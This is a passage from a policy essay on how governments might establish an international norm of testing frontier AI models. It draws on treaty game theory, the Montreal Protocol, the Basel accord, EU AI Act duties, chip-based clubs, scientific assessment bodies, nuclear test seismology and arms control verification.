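A country that complies loses 10 and gains 3 from its own compliance, so it ends up 7 worse off whatever the others do. A penalty on outsiders of at least c − b = 7 offsets this loss. If nine others comply, a country gets 20 inside the treaty and 27 minus the penalty outside it, so full membership is stable once the penalty reaches 7.

Members usually impose the penalty themselves, so its size depends on how many of them there are. Suppose each member's trade ban costs an outsider 1. Four members can then impose a total cost of only 4, and a fifth country stays out because joining is worthwhile only when more than seven countries already belong. If each ban costs an outsider 2, four members can impose 8, so the fifth country joins and the rest follow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*,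 call the membership level at which joining becomes worthwhile a tipping point. A treaty can help countries reach it by taking effect only after enough of them have ratified, so that no early member bears the cost alone.

Outsiders may retaliate, though. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed a "climate club" that would put tariffs on non-members, and his analysis assumed that they would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg drop that assumption and find that linking trade to the common good becomes, at best, a coordination game that can end with everyone joining or no one joining. In their laboratory experiment, groups used the link more often when any single player could trigger it, but they also failed more often. They did better overall when the link required enough votes to pass the tipping point.

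Payments have a different weakness. The four members could pay the fifth country 7 to join, which would cost each member 1.75 and bring it 3. But the fifth country would end up with 12 and the payers with 3.25 each, so every payer would rather have been the one holding out. Payments should work better where countries differ visibly, so that not all of them can claim the money.

### The Montreal Protocol

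Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. American consumers and then regulators turned against CFC spray cans, while European governments let their producers carry on. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost about a fifth of the world market because the United States acted alone.

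There were few CFC producers to persuade, and the American firm DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity. It had identified a substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In the early 1980s it stopped funding research on substitutes because no customer would pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was a large part of the reason. CFCs earned little by then, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only governments could create a market for them.

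Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that European governments worked closely with their own producers. His team once came across an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of the French firm Atochem. An Indian diplomat told him that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The countries that signed the protocol in September 1987 agreed to halve CFC production by 2000, but they still had to bring in governments that shared India's view.

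The parties to the Montreal Protocol used trade measures first. Under *Article 4*, in the text published by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme), members had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making these chemicals. A country that rejected a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals it covered, so members could add obligations and still put trade pressure on countries that refused them. But a non-member could keep trading if it showed that it was meeting the limits.

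The original text of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay compliance if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year (East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1989). *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. From 1990, rich members also paid into a Multilateral Fund that covered poorer members' costs of complying. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). The 0.3 kilogram limit settled in advance which countries could claim, and a UN scale set how much each contributor would pay.

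Standing expert panels reviewed the science, the available technology and the costs, and advised members on when to tighten the limits. The treaty began with 8 chemicals and eventually covered more than 90. The panels also helped governments reach agreement, because a government could accept a modest first step knowing that others would have to revisit it when the evidence changed.

Members never had to use the trade ban against a country that stayed out. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members would have gained by carrying it out, since the ban would have kept production from moving to countries without limits. Barrett and Dannenberg cite some statistical support from a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that the trade restriction caused early adoption by some countries to lead others to adopt.

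By Barrett's own account, the benefits of the Montreal Protocol's ban were so much larger than the costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Rich countries therefore hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade limits and payments mainly influenced poorer countries and firms that might have moved. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza et al., 2024) credits the treaty's success to its equity, flexibility and accountability. Because the treaty used all of these devices at once, its success cannot show which of them were necessary.

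The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, had a very weak penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it had to consent to its own next limit, so it could hold out for a generous one. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, and Barrett puts its 2005 emissions at 30 per cent above that target. A testing norm could fail in the same way if a developer that skipped a test owed extra tests on its next model but could negotiate which ones.

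The AI industry is concentrated, as the CFC industry was, but it has no close equivalent to CFC substitutes. DuPont expected to replace a low-margin product with one that sold for several times more, whereas a tested model is the same product with an added cost. The nearest parallel is that a developer with a large evaluation team might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals would find hard to meet.

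### From a two-country deal to the Basel accord

Banks fund their lending partly with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. More capital makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive, so a regulator that requires more capital without other countries doing the same may send business abroad. American regulators faced this problem after the 1982 debt crisis, when large Latin American borrowers could not repay American banks and Congress demanded stricter rules.

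In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced a common capital standard without waiting for the Basel Committee, a wider group of supervisors from twelve countries. New York and London were the main centres of international banking, and foreign banks operating there had to expect that the standard would apply to them. Japan reached agreement with the two countries within the year, and the Committee published its accord in July 1988. The accord required international banks to hold capital worth 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary company loans, and $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, which counted at half weight.

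Ethan Kapstein, in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), treats the accord largely as a solution to a shared problem. Every regulator wanted safer banks, but none wanted to put its own banks at a disadvantage. A common standard served both aims, although it took American and British market power to establish one. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), argue instead that American politicians wanted to please voters by tightening the rules without hurting American banks, and did so by imposing costs on foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks, which had been expanding with little capital.

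The two accounts differ over what Japan would have chosen freely. If it would have preferred no common standard, its signature shows only that the accord was better than losing access to New York and London. Japanese banks did win the right to count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on securities towards part of the requirement, but that concession fits either account. The dispute matters for AI because a testing norm could also spread widely and leave some of its members worse off than before anyone proposed it.

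In both the ozone and banking cases, the push for an international rule came from a country that had already burdened its own firms. American CFC producers had lost their domestic spray-can business, and American banks faced tighter capital rules regardless of what other countries did, so both had reason to want foreign competitors under the same rule. This suggests that a costly testing requirement in a country with leading developers would create demand for an international one, and that without a domestic requirement those developers have little reason to ask for an international one.

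### Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for using trade in this way. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. The organization would check whether a country had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

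The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The American aviation regulator also checks this oversight itself, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. In each of these fields, national regulators still deal with the firms. For AI, that would avoid giving foreign inspectors free access to a laboratory and its secrets. Countries that lack the staff could ask the new organisation to monitor firms for them.

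The plan gives countries a reason to punish those that stay outside it. After some years, a country would have to enforce the trade rules to keep its own certificate, so a government that went easy on an uncertified friend would risk losing access to certified markets. Governments usually have to act together to impose a penalty, but under this plan penalties would be the default unless governments acted together to avoid them.

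The import rule would be hard to apply to anything except AI models and services, because a car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing any. Barrett notes that they planned a ban on such goods but never adopted it, because experts found it impracticable. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products.

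A larger worry is whether the threat to bar a model would be credible. Barring another country's CFCs protected a member's own chemical industry, but barring the most capable AI model would deprive a member's businesses of it and leave them behind competitors abroad. Members would harm themselves most by carrying out the threat against the countries whose compliance mattered most. Barrett argues more generally that punishments tend to become less credible as they become more severe. A group of middle-sized markets might bar a second-rank developer with little harm to itself, but would hesitate to bar the leading one.

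### The European Union's rules

The European Union already makes access to its market depend on testing, without waiting for an international organisation. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. They apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

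A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four kinds of risk in particular: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to report to the EU's AI Office on each model and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

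Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

A developer that tests a model thoroughly for Europe has tested it for everyone else too, as long as it sells the same model everywhere. Europe's privacy law worked in much this way, and Trager and colleagues cite its influence on company policies and on regulation in at least 120 countries. But a developer can also release a model elsewhere first, or keep it out of Europe altogether, and the maximum fine does not matter to a company that has left the market. A developer's incentive to stay depends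 on how the revenue it would lose by leaving compares with the cost of testing and delay. The EU's rules also don't require other governments to test models, share results or accept the EU's findings, so Europe can enforce them for years without bringing an international norm much closer.

### Chips, models and help with testing

Chips give their suppliers more direct leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips. This is conceivable because the supply chain is so narrow. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. In return, members would share in research and the benefits of AI, as members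 of the nuclear regime get help with civilian nuclear power.

Chips are a good basis for a club because a supplier can refuse them to countries outside it, whereas safety from dangerous models reaches outsiders whether or not they contribute. Chips also wear out and go out of date, so buyers have a continuing reason to stay in good standing. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken it. Access to advanced chips might persuade a Gulf state or India to adopt a testing duty, but it gives the United States, which controls the supply, no reason to adopt one.

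Early access to new models could work similarly. A government that hosts a frontier developer might arrange for partner institutes to access a model before release, so they could test it in their own languages and fix weaknesses in their own software. Partners would want to keep that access, and the host government would get more testing than its own institute could do.

Help with testing is the cheapest inducement. Computing time, training and seconded staff would let members such as Kenya run models in the Network's joint exercises, for far less than Montreal's Multilateral Fund cost. The comparison is imperfect because the Fund paid countries to give up chemicals they were using or making, whereas a country without a frontier developer gives up little by endorsing a testing duty and would need little compensation. Paying for its institute would mainly enlarge the combined market of the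 countries that support the rule, and would make the country less attractive to a developer trying to avoid tests elsewhere.

### Leverage and who benefits from it

Countries with a large market, advanced chips or the best models may use these advantages to help their own firms and call the result a norm. Oatley and Nabors see the Basel Accord this way. Even a sincere government will find it convenient to require the tests its own developers already run. Barrett also raises the question of legitimacy, asking who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely others should punish it for refusing. If outsiders think the terms are unfair, trade measures to support them may only start a trade war. Trager and colleagues add that some states may try to use a monitoring body to obtain frontier laboratories' secrets.

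A norm can be useful even if some of its supporters are self-interested. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the coalition behind the ozone treaty as "the green and the greedy", and both groups helped protect the ozone layer. Supporters' motives matter less than whether outsiders can avoid the penalty by doing what the norm requires. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that had not joined could avoid the penalty by proving that it met the limits. A Japanese bank could stay in New York if it raised enough capital. A developer from any country can satisfy the European rules by testing properly, though the Commission decides what counts as proper. By contrast, testing by Chinese developers would not lift American controls on chip exports to China.

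By that standard, conditional access to chips is the most powerful of these inducements and the easiest to undermine. A government offered chips in return for a duty to test AI models has to believe that the supplier would still deliver them if the tests went well and that country's developers began to catch up.

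## The case for scientific assessment bodies

A scientific assessment body is a standing group of experts that reports to governments on the state of knowledge and leaves the rules to them. Advocates of such bodies hope to change what governments believe they gain from a testing norm, whereas side payments and trade measures change the gains themselves. They think governments avoid a duty to test largely because they don't know how dangerous frontier models are, or whether a test would reveal the danger. If they are right, a shared account of the danger would do more to persuade governments to accept the duty than chips or market access would.

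### How experts can change what governments want

The payoff tables for testing assume that each government knows its own payoffs. The political scientist Peter Haas doubts that governments usually do. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he argues that when a problem is technical and its effects are uncertain, leaders cannot work out their interests alone, so they turn to specialists. If specialists in several countries give the same advice, their governments may start to want the same thing without being paid or threatened.

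An epistemic community, in Haas's sense, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who agree on what is worth protecting, what causes the problem, how to judge evidence about it, and what kind of policy would help. Because they share standards of evidence, Haas expects them, unlike a lobby, to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their account of the causes. Their influence lasts when they take posts in ministries, where they can draft the national position.

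Haas's best-known case is the Mediterranean, whose coastal states agreed in the 1970s to reduce pollution despite bitter political disputes. Algeria's government at first suspected that pollution control was meant to hold back industry in poor countries, but later supported it. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), Haas reports that countries where marine scientists and ecologists gained influence in government went further than countries where they did not. The pattern fits his argument, though a government already inclined to act may also have been more willing to hire ecologists.

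In the earlier example of ten countries, testing cost a country 10 and brought every country, including that one, 3 in safety. Suppose governments arrived at the 3 because they believed that one country's testing makes an accident 0.3 percentage points less likely and that an accident would cost each country 1,000. If experts showed that the true figure was 1.1 points, each country would gain 11 from its own testing and would test without any treaty. If the true figure was 0.6 points, each would gain only 6, and the treaty would shrink to two members, as in the earlier case. Alarming findings therefore help a norm a great deal if they convince each government that its own testing is worth the cost, but may not help much otherwise.

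### Appointing the experts and approving the text

The best-known assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Governments nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects from the nominees. The authors review published research and do no new research for the panel. Their reports may describe policy options but not recommend one. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line, and the authors attend so they can reject wording that contradicts the evidence. A full set of reports takes five to seven years.

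Each of these choices has drawbacks. Governments are more likely to listen to experts they appoint, but those experts are also more likely to be acting on government instructions. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the text later, but it is slow and lets a few objectors weaken the wording. More frequent reports are more up to date but leave less time to win approval. A ban on recommendations lets governments with opposite policies accept the same findings, but it also lets them do so without acting on them.

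Expert groups can have a more practical mandate. The UN often asks such groups to study a question and make recommendations to the body that created them, but not to negotiate, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing from VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties. One of these groups spent twenty years working out how to detect nuclear tests.

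### The seismologists

In September 1957 the United States exploded a nuclear device deep enough under Nevada to keep all the radioactive products in the ground. A distant country could detect such a test only by its seismic waves. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the explosion only up to 400 kilometres away, then revised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after seismologists protested. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) notes that the revised figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan record behind it showed many equally strong signals that day.

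In 1958, experts from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva and discussed a network of 160 to 170 posts for detecting nuclear tests, which was never built. It would have identified about 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these unidentified events a year, and American experts estimated 100. Each estimate suited the experts' own government, because the Soviet Union disliked foreign inspectors and the United States wanted them.

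After another inconclusive meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system". For political reasons, the Group could consider only seismic methods. Soviet and British experts missed the first session but had joined by the fourth, a year later, and a Chinese seismologist was attending by 1986. A Conference on Disarmament progress report from around the time of the second trial lists experts from Iran, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and the United States at the same session.

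The Group had a basic design by 1978, with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it. The experts divided the data into two levels. Every station would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, which were short enough to send by telex over the world's weather network. Stations would send the full recording only when another country asked about a particular event.

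The experts then tested the system, mostly on natural earthquakes. They ran three large trials and many small ones, according to *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013).

| Trial | Participation | Data centres | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Worldwide exchange of signal measurements |
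| 1991 | Similar | The same three and Canberra | Digital recordings and direct links between centres |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | One, near Washington | A prototype of the treaty's own system |

The 1991 trial showed that the system did not need several centres, so the experts moved to a single one. They also divided the stations into about 50 that would send data continuously and about 100 that would send it on request. The third trial was still running when governments agreed the treaty in 1996. It continued until the new treaty organisation in Vienna was ready to take over. The organisation also received the prototype centre's software.

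The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that the negotiators relied heavily on the Group's results and members. The monitoring network has since detected the tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and all six by North Korea. The treaty's secretariat supplies the data but leaves member states to judge whether a violation has occurred. A country without its own seismologists is therefore poorly placed to judge, and so would be a government that received AI test results but had no staff able to interpret them.

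Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, credits its success partly to its official standing. Because it belonged to an intergovernmental conference, states sent experts and paid for stations and data centres. It had long mandates and only two chairmen in twenty years. Its members met for four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on the system between meetings. Governments could join without committing to negotiate a ban. VERTIC adds that for much of the Cold War the Group was the only continuing multilateral disarmament dialogue, and that it kept the idea of a ban alive when few governments wanted one.

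Most of this history comes from participants. Dahlman chaired the Group, Ringdal was its scientific secretary, and Console was an Italian delegate. They show convincingly that the Group supplied the treaty's monitoring system, but it is harder to show that the Group caused the treaty. Negotiations began sixteen years after the Group set out the basic design, and only once the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing. Even after twenty years of joint science, the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and opponents cited doubts about detecting small explosions. The treaty still has not entered into force because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so. Nevertheless, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and only a handful in the 25 years that followed.

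### Why agreement on climate science did not produce deep cuts

The IPCC won wider agreement than the seismologists sought. Almost every government belongs to it and has approved its summaries, including governments that depend on oil revenue. Its first report, in 1990, helped launch the negotiations that led to the 1992 UN climate convention. But by the IPCC's figures, the world emitted 54 per cent more greenhouse gas in 2019 than in 1990.

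The two bodies addressed different obstacles. The IPCC told governments how much damage emissions would do, but most of the benefit from one country's cuts goes to other countries, so a government could accept the findings and still prefer that others act. The seismologists studied whether a country could conduct a nuclear test undetected, and said little about whether tests were harmful. Several governments already saw advantages in a mutual ban but feared that a rival would cheat. Better detection reduced this fear directly, just as quicker detection makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated game.

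The seismologists could also demonstrate working equipment. Moscow had run a data centre in the first two trials and had seen the same signals, so Soviet officials did not have to trust an American estimate of what the network could detect. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that a large American-financed seismic station in Norway had registered every test on American and Soviet lists that were later compared with its records. Readers of an IPCC report have to rely much more on other people's measurements and models.

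The seismologists had an easier task than the IPCC, so the difference in results can't fairly be credited to their method alone. For the main nuclear powers, which had already tested for decades, giving up nuclear tests in 1996 was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up fossil fuels would have been. Emissions might also have grown faster without the IPCC. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels had an easier task too, since action cost little compared with the harm. Shared knowledge seems to help most when ignorance or suspicion is the main obstacle. Governments are both unsure of the danger from frontier AI and suspicious of each other, so both kinds of body would be useful.

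### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled partly on the IPCC. The commission would build agreement on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, while a separate organisation would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues expected politics and the small amount of existing research to make the commission's work difficult. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, became the chair of a similar effort soon afterwards.

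The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its mandate is to review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them, without recommending policies. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers decide the report's content. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The second edition describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how it will perform in use.

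The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They include Bengio, two Americans and two Chinese. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may not study military uses. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules. Delegates had less than a week before it began to consult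 their own experts about the panel's findings.

Neither body lets governments control its text line by line. This makes annual publication easier, but it also means a government that dislikes the findings can reject them without going back on anything it agreed to. American experts can sit on the UN panel while their government rejects it. Haas would ask whether those experts have influence at home, and the American vote suggests that they have little for now.

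### A count of governance arrangements in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi (Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led its November 2026 report, the first in a planned yearly series. Zeng had earlier represented China on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and European researchers, but everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or for the conference itself.

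Researchers assessed how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and three are poorer. The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a safety institute or has ever suspended an AI product. They grouped the questions under 22 topics and graded each country on each topic as S (the highest), A, B, C or D. An S or A means the arrangement is "relatively stable". The cutoff was 31 August 2026, and the researchers gave no overall scores or rankings.

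| Topic | Countries graded S or A, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | 14 |
| Independent verification and continuing compliance review | 10 |
| Mutual recognition of certificates, disputes and cross-border enforcement | 7 |
| Cross-border risk warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Mitigating risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

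These figures suggest that governments have found it easier to write standards and attend meetings than to check or restrict anything. But a country can meet the criteria without doing what the labels describe. It can get an A for independent verification with a voluntary certification scheme that has published findings on some AI systems, even if nobody there has tested a frontier model. An A for mutual recognition requires a record of cross-border cooperation on AI investigations, a ruling on a foreign AI provider, and either a channel for disputes or a review of foreign services, but the country need not recognise any foreign certificates. The only criterion about recognition itself is whether the country's accreditation body has signed a general international arrangement, and this is required only for an S. The seven countries therefore do not necessarily accept each other's tests of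 frontier models.

The writing group also acknowledges that a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in their listed sources, so secretive governments may look less prepared than they are. The group chose countries partly for the availability of information, and warns against extending the results to others. France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU laws, so three of the 24 cases are not fully independent. The method also treats countries the same whether or not they have a frontier developer, although a testing norm depends far more on those that do.

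The recommendations may matter more than the count. The writing group wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. It suggests that countries start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition. The Network has taken a similar path without China. This similarity is modest evidence that specialists in rival countries share beliefs about causes and methods, as Haas's theory requires, although the recommendations do not commit the Chinese government to anything.

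### Joint technical work and the pace of reports

None of the three AI bodies does what the seismologists did. The table compares how they and the two older bodies work.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the text | How often it reports | Does it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Governments | The experts | After each session | Yes |
| IPCC | Governments nominate, a bureau selects | Governments approve summaries line by line | Every five to seven years | No |
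| International AI Safety Report | The chair's team picks writers, governments nominate advisers | The writers | Yearly, with shorter updates | No |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The panel | Yearly | No |
| World Internet Conference | The organisers | The writing group | Yearly | Yes |

Of these, only the Group of Scientific Experts built and ran a system. The two AI panels assess evidence that others have produced, and the Beijing writing group examined public documents. The Network's joint exercises are closer to the seismologists' trials, because institutes in different countries ran the same tests and found out why their results differed. But a network without China, like a Group of Scientific Experts without the Soviet Union, gives the absent rival no reason to trust the results, even though it can improve the method.

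A joint AI group could start with material that nobody needs to hide, as the seismologists did when they practised on earthquakes. AI testers could use open models, which anyone can download. American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on the same models and publish their scores and settings, much as seismic stations routinely reported their measurements. They could then exchange full records where the scores differed. Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports a similar idea from a workshop in Singapore, where more than 20 specialists from over six countries discussed testing. The summary calls formal testing standards possibly premature and suggests that researchers jointly develop open sets of tests, though the participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

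The comparison with seismic monitoring is weaker when the models are secret. A Norwegian station could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's permission, but an outside institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. VERTIC found a similar difficulty when it asked whether a new expert group could prepare for the verification of nuclear disarmament. The group would have to deal with many kinds of material and facilities, some of them highly sensitive, and would need a much more complicated research plan than the seismologists had. A joint AI group could therefore show that its methods work on open models but still be unable to use them on the models that matter most.

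Its work would also go out of date faster. The seismologists' 1978 design could still serve as the basis for a treaty in 1996 because, although computers and communications had improved, earthquakes and explosions had not changed. A year between editions has already proved too long for the International AI Safety Report, which issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, between its first and second editions. The World Internet Conference's assessment was already more than two months old when it came out.

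Yearly reports are frequent enough for questions whose answers change slowly, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon, or what a good test has to control for. They can help governments agree on the principle that some models need testing before release. They are too infrequent to show which current models are dangerous, or whether last year's tests are still hard enough. Testing staff in different countries would have to answer those questions by working together all year, as the seismologists' colleagues did between sessions.

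## The case for settling verification first

A government may believe that frontier models are dangerous and still refuse to delay its own developers if it can't tell whether a rival is delaying too. Advocates of settling verification first therefore want governments to work out how to check compliance before negotiating burdensome obligations. The history of arms control offers a good deal of support for this view, but it also shows why governments find it hard to agree on inspections.

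### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the repeated dilemma, if the others take k rounds to notice a breach, cooperation pays only when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A patient party with d = 0.9 cooperates even if a breach would stay hidden for six rounds, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. At seven rounds the value falls to 0.48, and the party does better by cheating. If a round lasts two months, the others therefore have a year to find the breach. A larger gain from cheating shortens that time. If T rises to 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75, and the party still cooperates when a breach would stay hidden for two rounds, but not three.

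Inspectors rarely work to a fixed delay, however. Suppose that in each round they have a chance q of catching a breach. Cooperation then pays when

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

With d = 0.9 and the original payoffs, q needs to be only about 0.11, so inspectors can deter a breach even if they would miss it eight times out of nine. If T is 9, they need a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Quite poor verification can therefore support an agreement, as long as the parties are patient and inspections are repeated.

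### Why states refuse inspectors

If imperfect inspection is enough, it is puzzling that states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough of a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other wants to stop it. An agreement needs a minimum of openness, because below that level a state gains by cheating. There is also a maximum, above which the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose inspectors need a one-in-three chance of catching a breach. A deal is possible if the other state can safely allow enough access for a one-in-two chance, but not if it can safely allow only enough for one in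 five, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. States can avoid the problem if they can see enough from outside, with spies or satellites. If inspections put no secrets at risk, a deal is possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors can always look more closely.

The great powers limited large warships between the world wars without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance. Limits on armies and aircraft failed. France insisted on inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because they would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. Negotiators solved this problem in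 the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by narrowing the access. The American plan gave inspectors access to a single production plant and a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. They also treat domestic politics as secondary, although in their own account the Soviet leadership accepted inspections after concluding that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

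The trade-off could be worse for AI than it was for missiles. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, whereas an inspector who learns too much in a missile factory still doesn't have a missile. Verification is also difficult because outsiders may take honest mistakes for deliberately weak tests. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors never accuse a party that has complied, but note that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain.

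### Telling civil from military uses

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines which technologies make the trade-off severe. It considers how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and close inspection reveals more about other military and economic activity when the technology is widely used. The paper classifies 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, some in more than one period.

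| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements with narrow scope or intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

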